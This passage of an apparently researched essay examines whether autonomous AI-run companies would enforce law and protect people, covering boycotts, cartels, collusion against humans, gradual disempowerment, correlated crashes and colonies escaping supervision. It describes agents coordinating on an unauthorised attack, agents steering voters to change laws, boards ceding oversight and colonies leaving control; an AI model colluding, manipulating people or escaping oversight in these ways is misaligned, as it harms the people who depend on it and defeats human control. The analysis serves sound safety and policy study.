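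Google bought the company behind its advertising software in 2008, and the ruling on what to do about the monopoly came 18 years later. The lawsuit alone took more than three and a half years. In that time, an autonomous company that redesigned its agent every month would have gone through more than 40 versions, and the court would be deciding how to divide a company that no longer matched the evidence.

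## Would the companies enforce the law on one another and keep protecting people?

Moravec's police clause would let law-abiding companies act against an outlaw company as soon as they recognised it, whereas courts can take years to deal with a single monopoly. The companies would first refuse to trade with the outlaw and then, if necessary, use force. That would help people only if the companies acted against the outlaws that harm people and did not use the same powers for their own ends.

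### How a boycott would work

An autonomous company needs electricity, computing power and a bank account, and it usually gets them from other companies. Suppose one makes a profit of $20 million a year from lawful business and $5 million from crime. If the companies it depends on for half of its lawful profit refuse to deal with it until it reforms, it loses $10 million a year and would do better to give up the crime. If it depends on them for only a fifth of that profit, it loses $4 million a year, which is less than the crime brings in.

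A boycott can fail even if nearly every company joins it. If nine of the ten sellers of computing power refuse to serve an outlaw company, that company can still buy from the tenth, which can charge more because the outlaw has no other seller. So each seller that joins the boycott makes it more profitable for the rest to stay out.

Force might mean shutting down the outlaw's data centre or breaking into its computers. It matters most against a company with its own power station and chips, which a boycott would hardly hurt. But the outlaw would probably retaliate against the first company to attack. The law-abiding companies would also have to keep tools that can disable a large company, and those tools could probably disable a hospital or a government. Moravec wanted to stop companies selling dangerous powers to people, but his police clause requires the companies to hold such powers themselves.

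### Leaving it to the others

Even a company that wants an outlaw gone would rather let others pay to punish it. Suppose 100 law-abiding companies could defeat an outlaw if at least 60 of them joined a boycott. Joining costs a company $2 million in lost sales, and success is worth $5 million to each of the 100, including those that stayed out. A successful boycott would therefore bring them $500 million in total and cost them at most $200 million.

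Joining costs a company $2 million and changes the outcome only if exactly 59 of the other 99 join, because 60 are needed. In every other case, the company would be $2 million better off staying out. Joining therefore pays only if the chance that exactly 59 others join is at least 40 per cent. When the others decide independently, that chance is never above about 8 per cent, so no company joins.

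The law could avoid this problem by naming the 60 companies that must take part. Each would know that the boycott would fail without it, so staying out would mean giving up $5 million to save $2 million. But the boycott would also fail if just one of them didn't act, whether by mistake or for a bribe.

Moravec's solution was to build the duty into the agents. If the scoring layer subtracts more than $2 million for trading with an outlaw, the company joins the boycott without working out whether others will. Market selection then favors companies that have lost this clause, because they get the same $5 million benefit without paying the $2 million. They can invest the money they save and outgrow the companies that do the policing.

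Under a further rule, any company that trades with an outlaw could become an outlaw too, so a seller would risk all its other business for the sake of one sale. As long as everyone believes this threat, nobody has to carry it out. However, punishment based on a false accusation could spread quickly, because companies would have to drop the accused firm, then any firm that kept trading with it, and then any firm that kept trading with those. The companies therefore need a reliable way to find out who is an outlaw.

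### The law merchant

Medieval merchants had a similar problem when they traded with strangers from distant towns, because a town's court could do little about a merchant who had already gone home. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) explains how private judges might have kept order anyway. The judges applied a commercial code known as the law merchant and enforced it mainly through the threat of losing future trade.

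The model begins with traders who may never meet the same partner twice. Cheating can still be deterred if everyone knows how everyone else has behaved, because the next trader a cheat meets can punish it. If nobody knows anything about a new partner's past, cheating at every opportunity is the only equilibrium. Telling everyone everything would be impractical in a large community, so a judge keeps only a list of traders who have failed to pay damages.

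Before each deal, both traders pay the judge a fee to check whether the other is on a list of traders who have refused to pay damages. They trade honestly if neither is on the list, and otherwise they don't trade. A trader who is cheated can bring a complaint only if he paid for the check beforehand. The judge then awards damages. No one can force the cheat to pay, but if he refuses, his name goes on the list and nobody will trade with him again.

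For this to work, the damages have to fall within a certain range. Suppose an honest deal earns each trader $100, checking a name costs $20, cheating an honest partner earns $300, and bringing a complaint costs $50. Damages must be at least $200, or cheating would still pay, and at least $50, or victims would not complain. But they cannot exceed the value of staying in the market, or the cheat would rather leave than pay. A trader in good standing earns $80 a round after the fee, so the future rounds are worth

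80 × δ/(1 − δ).

With δ at 0.9, future trade is worth $720, so any award between $200 and $720 works. If δ is below about 0.71, future trade is worth less than $200 and no award works. A failing company could therefore ignore the judge, because it has little future trade to lose.

Within these limits the system is fairly robust. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating earns seven times as much as an honest deal. Checking costs a third of the profit from an honest deal, complaining costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost on the way to the victim. Honest trade is still an equilibrium if the discount factor δ is at least 0.9.

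Checking a stranger's record protects other traders, so each would prefer to leave the checking to someone else. The rule that only a trader who has checked may complain solves this free-rider problem, because partners have an incentive to cheat a trader who cannot complain. Refusing to trade with someone on the list is also in a trader's own interest, because a listed trader has no reputation left to protect and would cheat.

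A dishonest judge could threaten to list an innocent trader who refused to pay a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues find that traders can resist this if they expect one payment to invite further demands, since a judge who carries out the threat only loses fees. They think it is harder to stop a cheat from bribing the judge to hide an unpaid award. With the figures above, a hidden cheat could make another $280 from its next victim, after the fee, and offer the judge a share. In an economy of autonomous companies, another company would probably keep the list and face the same temptation.

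### Who kept order at the fairs?

The best-known setting for this story is the Champagne fairs, in what is now north-eastern France, which dominated European trade in the thirteenth century. The fairs partly inspired the model by Milgrom and colleagues, but historical records show the state playing a much larger part than in the model. *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) reports that the counts of Champagne ran several levels of public courts that heard merchants' cases. The supposedly private judges were fair-wardens whom the counts appointed, and by the 1260s they could impose fines, confiscate goods and imprison people.

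The counts did use boycotts, but they imposed them as rulers. After men from Piacenza robbed some Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242 or 1243, the count threatened to ban every merchant from Piacenza unless the victims were compensated. Because he controlled entry to the fairs, he didn't need to persuade hundreds of traders to stop trading with Piacenza.

The model therefore shows that a boycott could keep order without a state, but the fairs are poor evidence that this happened. Milgrom and colleagues also explain why states later took over enforcement. A state that can seize property may enforce contracts more cheaply, because it does not need every trader to pay for a check before every deal.

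A strong protector can itself be a danger. The French crown took control of Champagne in 1285, and in January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at one of the fairs and confiscated their goods. Tax receipts from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298, according to Edwards and Ogilvie. The crown had badly damaged one of its own sources of income, even though peaceful trade would probably have earned it more in the long run.

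### Police or cartel?

Some libertarians want to replace the state with private agencies that sell protection. If a customer of one agency accused a customer of another of burglary, the two agencies would go to an arbitrator, since fighting is expensive. In *Law as a Public Good*, the economist Tyler Cowen (1992) objected that agencies able to cooperate in this way could also form a cartel.

Cowen, in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, argues that protection is a network industry, meaning that a firm must cooperate with its competitors to provide a useful service. A supermarket can still sell groceries during a price war, but an agency cannot protect its customers if all the other agencies ignore its decisions. The network of agencies can therefore destroy an outlaw agency by cutting it off or using force, and it can do the same to an agency that merely charges less.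 New entrants and members that break the agreement usually bring cartels down, but here neither could attract customers. The network could then divide up the country and collect taxes, which would make it a government.

A police clause would turn ordinary companies into a network of this kind. If a company undercut a cartel and the cartel could get it declared an outlaw, the company's bank and electricity supplier might cut it off the same day, before it had sold much. An agent might well try to get a competitor outlawed, much as GPT-5.6 Sol reported a competitor in the vending-machine tests.

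The economist David Friedman replied to Cowen in *Law as a Private Good* (1994), and Cowen's rejoinder summarises the exchange. Friedman thought outlaw agencies would lose customers without any joint action against them. One possible reason is that an agency that promised to shield the guilty would attract criminals, whose constant disputes would make it expensive to run, and honest customers would not want to help pay for them. Friedman also expected there to be so many agencies that collusion would be difficult. He accepted that a network could use force to dominate the market but doubted that it would. He argued that coups are prevented mostly by restraint "interior to the men with guns", and he thought businessmen were less hungry for power than politicians.

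Cowen was not persuaded. He argued that some customers would pay well for an agency that never handed them over for trial, so competition might favour outlaw agencies. He saw little difference in temperament between businessmen and officials. He thought the number of agencies mattered less than the number of independent authorities with the final say, since a country can have many police forces that all work together. He added that if there were too many agencies to collude, there would also be too many to cooperate in punishing outlaws.

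His point about final decisions applies strongly to AI agents. Even 10,000 companies would have only one source of final decisions if they all consulted the same list of outlaws, or used copies of the same agent to decide who belongs on it.

Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, questioned whether law enforcement needs a network. According to Cowen, Caplan argued that each agency could make a separate agreement with each of the others, and that such agreements would not imply collusion. Separate agreements would make a cartel harder to organise, but 100 agencies would need 4,950 of them.

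In *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (2003), Caplan and Stringham reply more generally that Cowen failed to distinguish cooperation that enforces itself from cooperation that does not. Once most railways use the same track width, a railway that switches to another mainly hurts itself, so nobody needs to punish it. A price agreement is different because each member gains by cutting its price while the others keep theirs high. Firms may therefore be good at the first kind of cooperation and bad at the second.

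Dominant networks have not always kept their members. In nineteenth-century New England, the Suffolk Bank ran a system through which banks redeemed one another's notes. Discontented banks supported a rival, the Bank of Mutual Redemption, and many of the Suffolk's clients left for it when it opened in 1858. However, the Suffolk had no way to shut its rival down by force.

Whether autonomous companies would boycott one that breaks the law depends largely on whom it harms. If it cheats its suppliers, they protect themselves by refusing to deal with it, so the boycott needs no outside enforcement. If it evades tax or dumps waste, it may still treat its suppliers well, and each supplier that turns it away gives up a profitable sale. That boycott needs the same kind of discipline as a price cartel, so companies able to sustain it would also be well equipped to fix prices against the people it protects.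 Caplan and Stringham's distinction therefore gives reason for hope where the victims are companies, but much less where they are pensioners or people living downstream.

In *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson agreed with Friedman that outlaws would probably lose customers, and with Caplan that a private legal system might need little collusion to do its ordinary work. But he thought even a small chance of severe collusion would put most people off, because the harm could be so great. He therefore proposed a compromise in which private firms would handle enforcement and the choice of law, while a central government would handle national defence and antitrust, so that it could break up an alliance of agencies before the alliance became a tyranny.

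That government would have to be stronger than any alliance it might need to break up. Hanson thought public opinion might keep the government to its two tasks. In Moravec's scheme, people would still elect the government, so they would have some control over the one body able to restrain the companies. If the government's soldiers and investigators were AI agents from the same few suppliers, that control might be weaker than it looked.

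### Law as a substitute for shared values

Hanson has also argued that people should rely more on law than on shared values for protection from machines far more capable than themselves. He compares this to choosing a country to retire in. You would care whether its inhabitants obeyed the law and respected your property, and much less about how they answered surveys of their values. You might even prefer them to be clever and productive, since that would make what you wanted to buy cheaper.

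On this view, people in an economy of machines would live on their savings, investments or pensions. The machines would respect people's property because they would need the same property law to deal with one another. People would live comfortably in a very rich world but would not be central to it.

Developers who could build agents to obey the law could presumably also build them to care about people, and they could try to do both. Law would still matter, because it can restrain a company with bad values as long as enough others enforce it, whereas values protect people only if nearly every powerful company has the right ones. But this doesn't explain why the other companies would enforce the law for people who could do nothing for them in return.

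The AI researcher Katja Grace at first doubted Hanson's claim, then partly changed her mind after asking what keeps law in place among people. She uses "law" narrowly, to mean the arrangement that stops some members of a society from dominating others. Under this arrangement, everyone in a very large group commits in advance to side with the victim, so any bully faces a much stronger opponent. By her definition, a statute that allowed everyone to rob a particular minority would break the law.

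The strongest members could still abandon the arrangement together and rob the weak, but they would first have to organise a majority without anyone reporting them. Suppose one of 100 equally powerful companies needs 50 others for a plot against people, and each company it approaches has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance of recruiting all 50 without being reported is about 8 per cent. Companies that hear of the plot also have a reason to report it, since they could be punished for keeping quiet.

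Even if the companies could safely rob people, it might not be worth it, because a majority that has robbed one group may rob another. If people own 5 per cent of all property and the companies take it, each company becomes about 5.3 per cent richer. If each then has a 5 per cent chance of being the next victim and losing everything, the expected loss cancels the gain. The less people own, the smaller the risk needed to deter the companies. If people owned 1 per cent of all property, they would be safe if the robbery gave each company just over a 1 per cent chance of being next.

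Grace thought neither of these protections depended on human nature, so both might carry over to machines. She was less sure how much of the present order rests on compassion, or on people's habit of doing what others do. As a test, she considered groups that many people would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. Societies often treat these groups badly, but she thought the law still gave them some protection, though she said she had not studied the question in depth.

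### When the plotters know whom to join

Her argument works best when power is spread among many independent companies. If three companies together hold more than half the power, the plotter needs only two recruits, and the chance of a leak falls from 92 per cent to about 10 per cent. Identical agents would also make a leak less likely, because a company whose 50 recruits all run copies of its own agent can predict their answers by asking what it would do itself. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined an unauthorised attack, so AI agents can already coordinate on wrongdoing.

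Grace's main exception is a society with one very clear dividing line. If a majority wants to rob some minority but cannot openly discuss which one, each possible plotter in a society of many overlapping groups may fear ending up among the victims. In a society of humans and machines, everyone can guess where the line will be. Each machine can then expect the others to join, so the plot needs less of the recruitment that might expose it.

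A clear line between humans and machines also makes the companies less afraid of being robbed next, because once the machines have robbed the humans, they may see no equally obvious group to rob. If the chance of becoming a later victim is 1 per cent instead of 5 per cent, each company in the earlier example expects to end up about 4 per cent richer, so robbing people is profitable.

The Flemish merchants of 1297 had a similar weakness. The king's officials could tell who was Flemish, and merchants from elsewhere could hope that only the Flemish were in danger. But French kings had already arrested Italian merchants and demanded money for their release, and they kept taking large payments from them afterwards.

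Grace suggested blurring the line between people and machines. A society could contain many kinds of machines and mixtures of human and machine, tied to people by trade and friendship, and apply the same laws to everyone. Moravec's scheme does nearly the opposite. Only people vote, companies pay for people's pensions, and the companies obey laws that humans wrote specifically for them. An autonomous company also has no human managers who might object to a plot. These distinctions give people power as long as the rules hold, but they would also help the companies recognise each other as a group if they decided to break the rules.

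### Trade as a reason for peace

People might be safer if the companies had something to lose by attacking them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving capable AI systems three rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue those who harm them.

Under present law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If the system's goals match its owner's by only 40 per cent, the owner would gain by replacing it with one whose goals match by 80 per cent. The system therefore has a reason to resist being replaced, and its resistance gives people more reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best move is to disable the other first.

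They do not think threats would help, because a system that already expects to be shut down has little more to lose. A right not to be shut down would be hard to trust, since people could withdraw it as AI became more dangerous. A contract in which both sides promised never to attack would be worthless, because nobody would be left to sue after a successful attack.

Courts can, however, enforce small bargains. For example, people might provide computing power in return for a cure for a disease, and both sides would be better off. A long series of such bargains could be worth far more than a single victory over the other side, which would end the bargaining.

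Suppose each side chooses once whether to attack, with the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma: 3 each for shared peace and 5 for a lone attacker. Now let peace also bring each side a gain from trade of t in every round. If the other side is peaceful, attacking is no better than peace when

3 + t/(1 − δ) ≥ 5.

With δ at 0.9, t needs to be only 0.2, so even a modest trade can make peace an equilibrium. But with these payoffs, a side that expects an attack still does better to attack, since it gets 1 instead of 0. Each side must therefore also believe that the other wants peace.

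Salib and Goldstein add that rights make duties enforceable, because an AI system with property has something a court can take. Autonomous companies would have all three rights from the start, so they would meet the legal conditions for this kind of peace. It is less certain whether trade with people would remain valuable enough to them.

### If people have little to sell

Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something worth trading for longer than many commentators think. People may remain better than machines at some tasks. Even if they do not, comparative advantage, which Hall also relied on, could still make trading with them worthwhile.

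As in Hall's example, this does not make trade more profitable than theft. Suppose a person's work is worth $10 a day to a company, while the land that feeds the person would earn the company $50 a day as a solar farm. If the company has to respect the person's ownership of the land, it can pay, say, $5 a day for the work and gain $5. If it can take the land at little cost, it gains nearly $50 a day.

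Whether the companies as a group gain more from peace with people or from seizing their property depends on the value of future trade with people, the value of what people own, and the cost of taking it. Suppose trade with people earns the companies $10 billion a year. At 5 per cent interest, counting this year's profit, that is worth $210 billion today. If people own property worth $1,000 billion and seizing it would cost the companies $900 billion in damage, seizure would gain them $100 billion, so peace is better. Seizure becomes more profitable than peace if trade falls to $4 billion a year, which is worth $84 billion today, or if better weapons cut the damage to $700 billion. Progress in AI could cause both changes by making human work less useful and human resistance easier to overcome.

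Moravec's scheme is especially vulnerable to the companies acting together to stop supporting people, because the money they earn from people is money they first paid in tax. If the companies pay $100 billion in tax and pensioners spend it all on their products, the companies as a group get their money back but have given away $100 billion worth of goods. A single company still wants human customers, since it owes its tax whether or not anyone buys from it. But the companies as a group would be richer if they all stopped paying the tax and kept the goods.

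They could stop only by acting together, which brings back Grace's argument. The companies' trade with each other would be far larger than their trade with people and would not shrink in the same way. If attacking people would also start a fight among the companies, they would risk all of that trade for a comparatively small gain. But if they could attack people without fighting each other, that trade would not protect people.

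### Setting rivals to watch each other

David Brin's argument requires only that the companies compete, not that they need people. In answer to Hanson, Brin pointed out that for some 6,000 years small groups used minor advantages to oppress almost everyone else. He thinks fair markets appeared only where something stopped the most powerful from cheating, and that rivalry did this by making powerful people and institutions hold one another to account. He hopes AI systems could do the same if many of them competed, but not if one became dominant, so he thinks the law must effectively prevent power from becoming centralised.

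A rival is better placed than a person to understand what another company's agent is doing. A reward could also remove the rival's reason for leaving enforcement to others. Suppose a company that evades tax is fined $50 million, and the state pays $10 million of that to whichever rival proves the offence. Companies can then make money by policing one another, and those that are good at it will grow.

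The outlaw could try to buy its rivals' silence. If only one rival has the evidence, the outlaw can offer it $11 million, which is more than the reward and much less than the penalty. If five or more rivals have the evidence, the payments would total at least $55 million, which the outlaw could not afford. But if those rivals all run copies of one agent that cares about their combined earnings, the outlaw can offer them $11 million to share, because only one of them could have collected the reward. Brin's proposal therefore needs several independent agents, not just several companies.

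It also needs someone to check the evidence, since companies would have a strong incentive to falsely accuse competitors. If the companies judged the accusations themselves, they could use that power to enforce a cartel, as Cowen feared. A court that answered to voters would be less likely to allow this. But the court could reward companies only for exposing rivals' breaches of the law, so companies might still displace people by lawful means.

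## Could the economy fail people while every company obeys the law?

Paying companies to expose each other's crimes does not protect people from legal conduct that harms them. Without breaking any rules, the companies could stop making things for people, get the rules changed, crash at the same time, or move somewhere the rules do not apply.

### Companies that trade only with each other

*Ascended Economy?*, a Slate Star Codex post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, starts with a hypothetical company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program.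 A fund run by another algorithm buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between automated companies. Each change makes business sense, but together they leave a company that is of no use to anyone outside business.

In Alexander's simplest version, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could keep buying from each other without human customers, as long as each robot produces at least as much steel as it takes to build. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and produces 12 tonnes before it wears out. Each robot supplies the steel for 1.2 new ones, so the companies grow by 20 per cent with every generation of robots. If a robot produces only 9 tonnes, they shrink by 10 per cent each generation unless they get steel from elsewhere. A real version would also need power, chips, transport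 and repairs, and therefore many companies.

Alexander doubted that such a loop would form except by accident. The first companies had to sell to people, and each later layer sold to the one before it, so every company should serve people directly or indirectly. But he worried that small departures from what people wanted could add up over a hundred layers of companies. As a rough illustration, if each layer preserves 97 per cent of the purpose of the one it serves, less than 5 per cent of the original purpose remains after a hundred layers.

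The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a less accidental route in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his scenario, highly automated companies negotiate and deliver faster than others, so they increasingly deal with one another. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities, together with factories that can build almost anything, form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Their board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people are sure, they depend too heavily on the companies to shut them down. The companies then use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. All of this is legal if the law does not limit how much of these resources a company may use.

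A critic commenting on the post asked why a company that served its shareholders would do any of this. Such a company could automate and trade as fast as its rivals, then spend the proceeds on whatever its shareholders wanted, including food. Critch replied that the boards would give up control gradually. Consulting a board slows an agent down, so each board tells its agent to consult it less, while wishing that the other boards would stop doing the same. They would all be better off if they agreed to keep the consultations, but competition law might prevent this.

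The two also disagreed about how much a company would have to spend to look after people. Suppose two companies each earn 10 per cent a year on their capital. One reinvests everything, while the other gives people 1 per cent of its earnings and so grows by 9.9 per cent a year. After a century the first company is about 10 per cent larger than the second. If the second company instead gives away half its earnings, the first ends up about 105 times as large. The critic thought the necessary share would be tiny. Critch agreed about the long run, but expected companies that ignored people to gain a decisive lead early, when supporting everyone would still take a large share of a small economy.

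### Who would own the companies?

People can be entitled to all of an economy's profits without controlling its companies. Alexander suggested, without being sure, that people would always be the "stockholders of last resort" because they put up the money for the first companies, but this is right only about the profits. For example, five companies might each earn $10 billion a year and own 15 per cent of each of the other four. The group would then hold 60 per cent of every company, and people would hold 40 per cent. If the companies paid out all they received, each would pay a dividend of $25 billion, made up of its own $10 billion and $15 billion from the other four. People would get 40 per cent of that, or $10 billion, from each company, which adds up to all the profit. But they would have only 40 per cent of the votes, so the companies could outvote them, pay no dividend and reinvest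 for ever.

Company law in many countries stops a subsidiary from voting on its parent's affairs, but none of these five is a subsidiary. A rule against any company voting its shares in another would return control to people.

Shareholders with votes also need to know what they are voting on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any sudden takeover by AI. In an online discussion of the paper, one participant admitted to having very little sense of what the companies they held shares in were doing, and suspected that many chief executives did not know much better. Another agreed, but saw no massive gap between what shareholders want and what companies do. Such a gap may open once AI agents run the companies. Slate Star Codex points out that an agent with the goal of maximising shareholder value could pursue it regardless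 of whether the shareholders are alive to benefit.

People might be safer if they owned something that every company needed. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which the users' agents could spend at auctions for shared resources such as computing power. The aim is to be fair to users whose agents differ in ability. But if companies could get computing power only with this currency, and had to buy the currency from people, people would always have something to sell.

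The companies in a production web would remain peaceful and obey the law, but the protection of people would fail. This failure would be hard to see from inside the companies because business would be going well.

### When the law changes

Both the currency and Moravec's tax-funded pensions would last only as long as the laws behind them. Moravec expected companies to build ever more accurate models of human psychology to win customers, and to steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He was writing about sales, but customers also vote, so companies could use the same methods to get those laws changed.

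Suppose 52 million out of 100 million voters support a tax that costs companies $100 billion a year. The companies can abolish it by changing the minds of just over 2 million supporters, so each switched vote is worth nearly $50,000 a year to them. Even if one of 100 equal companies paid for the whole campaign, it would save $1 billion a year, or almost $500 per switched vote.

Companies could also lobby legislators directly, and a change in the law is worth more to them the more strictly their agents obey it. But the law can also fail people by staying the same. Suppose pensions start at half of the economy's output and rise only in line with prices, which stay level, while output grows by 10 per cent a year. After 25 years, pensions amount to less than 5 per cent of output. Pensioners can still buy the same goods, but companies now have about 20 times as much as pensioners to spend on land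 or political campaigns.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that such pressures reinforce each other. A state that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them content and represented. That reason weakens once the state's revenue comes from machines. AI also gives the state more influence over what its citizens read and believe, which makes it harder for them to organise. The philosopher Petr Jedlička summarises the political end point as an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, with no means for people to take part. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this. They say that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for stopping it, and that it could end in human extinction.

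### Countries that undercut each other

A government that wants to protect its pensioners must also keep companies from leaving. Moravec thought poorer countries could catch up quickly by offering companies land and raw materials at lower tax rates, since companies would no longer need a trained population. He also expected large countries to matter less and small communities to set more of the taxes, so more places would compete for the same companies.

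Governments that keep taxes high are in much the same position as companies in a cartel. If one country cuts its rate slightly, it can attract companies from all the others. With 5 per cent interest and tax rates that change once a year, the cartel formula implies that at most 21 equal members can sustain an agreement, and the world has nearly 200 countries. Real companies cannot all move overnight, which helps the high-tax countries, but small countries have an especially strong reason to undercut. If the world's companies made $10 trillion a year and all moved to a country of 1 million people, a tax of 0.5 per cent would give every citizen $50,000 a year. A country of 100 million would need a tax of 50 per cent to do the same.

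Governments can try to limit tax competition by acting together. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinationals. In economic terms this is a cartel, though in Moravec's economy it would benefit pensioners. Its members have struggled to maintain the agreement, and in 2025 the G7 governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main provisions.

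A country could instead tax sales to its own residents, which a company cannot avoid by moving its factories. That works as long as residents have income besides the pensions this tax funds. If they live entirely on pensions funded only by a tax that takes half of what they spend, each year's pensions will be half the size of the last. The country would then also have to tax trade between companies, or things that cannot move, such as land and mineral deposits.

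### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People have often resisted new technologies or changed how others used them. They also act on what they expect. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, their withdrawals make it fail, even if it was sound. Fear of an AI-run economy could likewise cause a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before that economy exists. The campaign against Argentina's bill on automated companies began before the country had any such companies.

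This is a good reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect people to stop it, because they would need the means to resist as well as the will. Workers can strike, and taxpayers can refuse to pay. Pensioners in a fully automated economy could do neither, and would have to rely on their votes, protests and choices as customers. Resistance therefore looks most promising early on, while companies still need human workers.

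*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, another critical response, estimates that such outcomes are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals. It suggests people could deal with the problems as they emerge. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and AI systems that shared our aims might give us more effective control.

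That last argument is persuasive for an AI system that works for people, but the agents in an autonomous company work for the company. People could have their own AI advisers to study bills, warn them about slow changes and bargain for them. However, the companies could probably afford the most capable assistants, and Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. An adviser that always followed the law would also be limited to the methods the law still allowed, even if the companies had already weakened the right to protest or to sue.

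In all these cases the companies remain peaceful and obey the law. The protection disappears through elections, lobbying and budgets, so courts have no reason to step in.

### Lawful agents that crash together

The companies might also fail people suddenly and unintentionally. Alexander mentions two pricing programs that accidentally raised the price of a book about fly genetics to more than $20 million. One seller's program set its price at about 99.8 per cent of the other's, while the other seller's program set its price at about 127 per cent of the first's. Each rule was legal and fairly sensible on its own, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 each round, so a book that started at $100 would pass $20 million after 52 rounds.

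Something similar happened to the American stock market in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to a joint report by the two federal market regulators, a fund manager set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. This raised the trading volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points during the day, or about 9 per cent, most of it within minutes.

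An automatic rule then paused the futures market for five seconds. Buyers returned, and most share prices recovered within about a quarter of an hour. The large sale and the rapid reselling were legal. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders in the same market that day, but researchers disagree about how much they contributed to the fall.

Similar agents make this kind of crash more likely. In a simple example, 100 companies hold the same asset, and each sells once the price has fallen by a certain amount. Each sale lowers the price by another 0.1 percentage points. If one company sells after a fall of 1 per cent, another after 2 per cent, and so on up to 100, then a fall of 5 per cent causes five sales. The fall then stops at 5.5 per cent. If all 100 companies run the same agent and sell after a fall of 5 per cent, they sell at once and the total fall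 is 15 per cent.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* adds that a supervisor may not notice such a failure. When every agent confidently reaches the same conclusion, many independent checks seem to have confirmed it, but the agents may only share a flaw.

Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, see the flash crash as a warning about markets in which AI agents trade with each other. They think the most important factor is how "permeable" the boundary is between such a market and the human economy, because a crash can spread through a permeable boundary. They expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge by default, since no single company or government controls the boundary.

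Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of protection. Automated overseers would watch the market constantly, enforce simple rules and flag anything strange. A second layer of automated judges could freeze an agent or hold back a transaction while they gathered evidence, and only the hardest cases would go to human experts. Agents might also trade in a separate currency, with human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money, so that a collapse in one would do less damage to the other. They recommend trying such arrangements on a small scale first, for example by letting agents manage a university campus's electricity.

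These ideas suit an economy that agents only partly run. They would protect people less in an economy of autonomous companies, because food, electricity and pensions would all come from the agents' market. Freezing a faulty agent is safe if it trades shares but dangerous if it runs a power station. The five-second trading pause in 2010 worked because some traders came back with a different view of the price, whereas 100 copies of one agent might all sell again. The overseers would therefore need to run different models from the companies they watched.

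In a crash, ordinary trade between companies breaks down, though it is the kind of stability that lasts longest in the earlier cases. If people's supplies stop, they lose their protection too. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but a week without electricity would do harm that nobody could reverse.

### Companies beyond the law's reach

A company can also legally escape the law by moving to where it does not apply. Moravec thought that demanding customers on Earth would keep companies doing research, and that high taxes on large, dangerous facilities would push that research into space. A small colony of robots could land on an asteroid and build everything else using local rock and sunlight. In an extract from Platt's interview in Elon University's database of predictions, Moravec considers what happens if the parent company then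 goes out of business and leaves its research division unsupervised. He calls the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

Going bankrupt is not a crime, and the colony would not need to rebel. Its built-in laws cover taxes, customers and human rights, so they would rarely apply to it. Moravec expected the laws to matter less and less as the colony redesigned itself without direction from voters. Delay would make the colony harder to deal with, because if it doubled in size every year, it would be about 1,000 times larger after a decade.

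He had two partial answers. The police clause could grow into a planetary defence, and former companies might keep much of their corporate law anyway, because a reputation for decency helps anyone who expects to trade for a very long time. But that gives the colony a reason to be decent only to its trading partners, and Earth might have nothing it wanted. On paper, the colony would still be subject to law, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to keep supervising them. The difficulty is paying for that supervision once the company has gone. Some governments make mining companies set money aside to clean up their mines, and a similar rule could pay for someone to take over an abandoned colony or switch it off.

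On Earth, a company could register in a country with weaker rules. Slate Star Codex imagines an automated ride-hailing service that takes payment in Bitcoin and offers a share of its income to anyone who supplies computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but it could not destroy the company without arresting every driver and passenger. This probably overstates the problem, because the service needs cars on the streets, and the police could impound a few hundred of them or fine the drivers until the rest gave up. A company that sells only software or advice would be much harder to stop.

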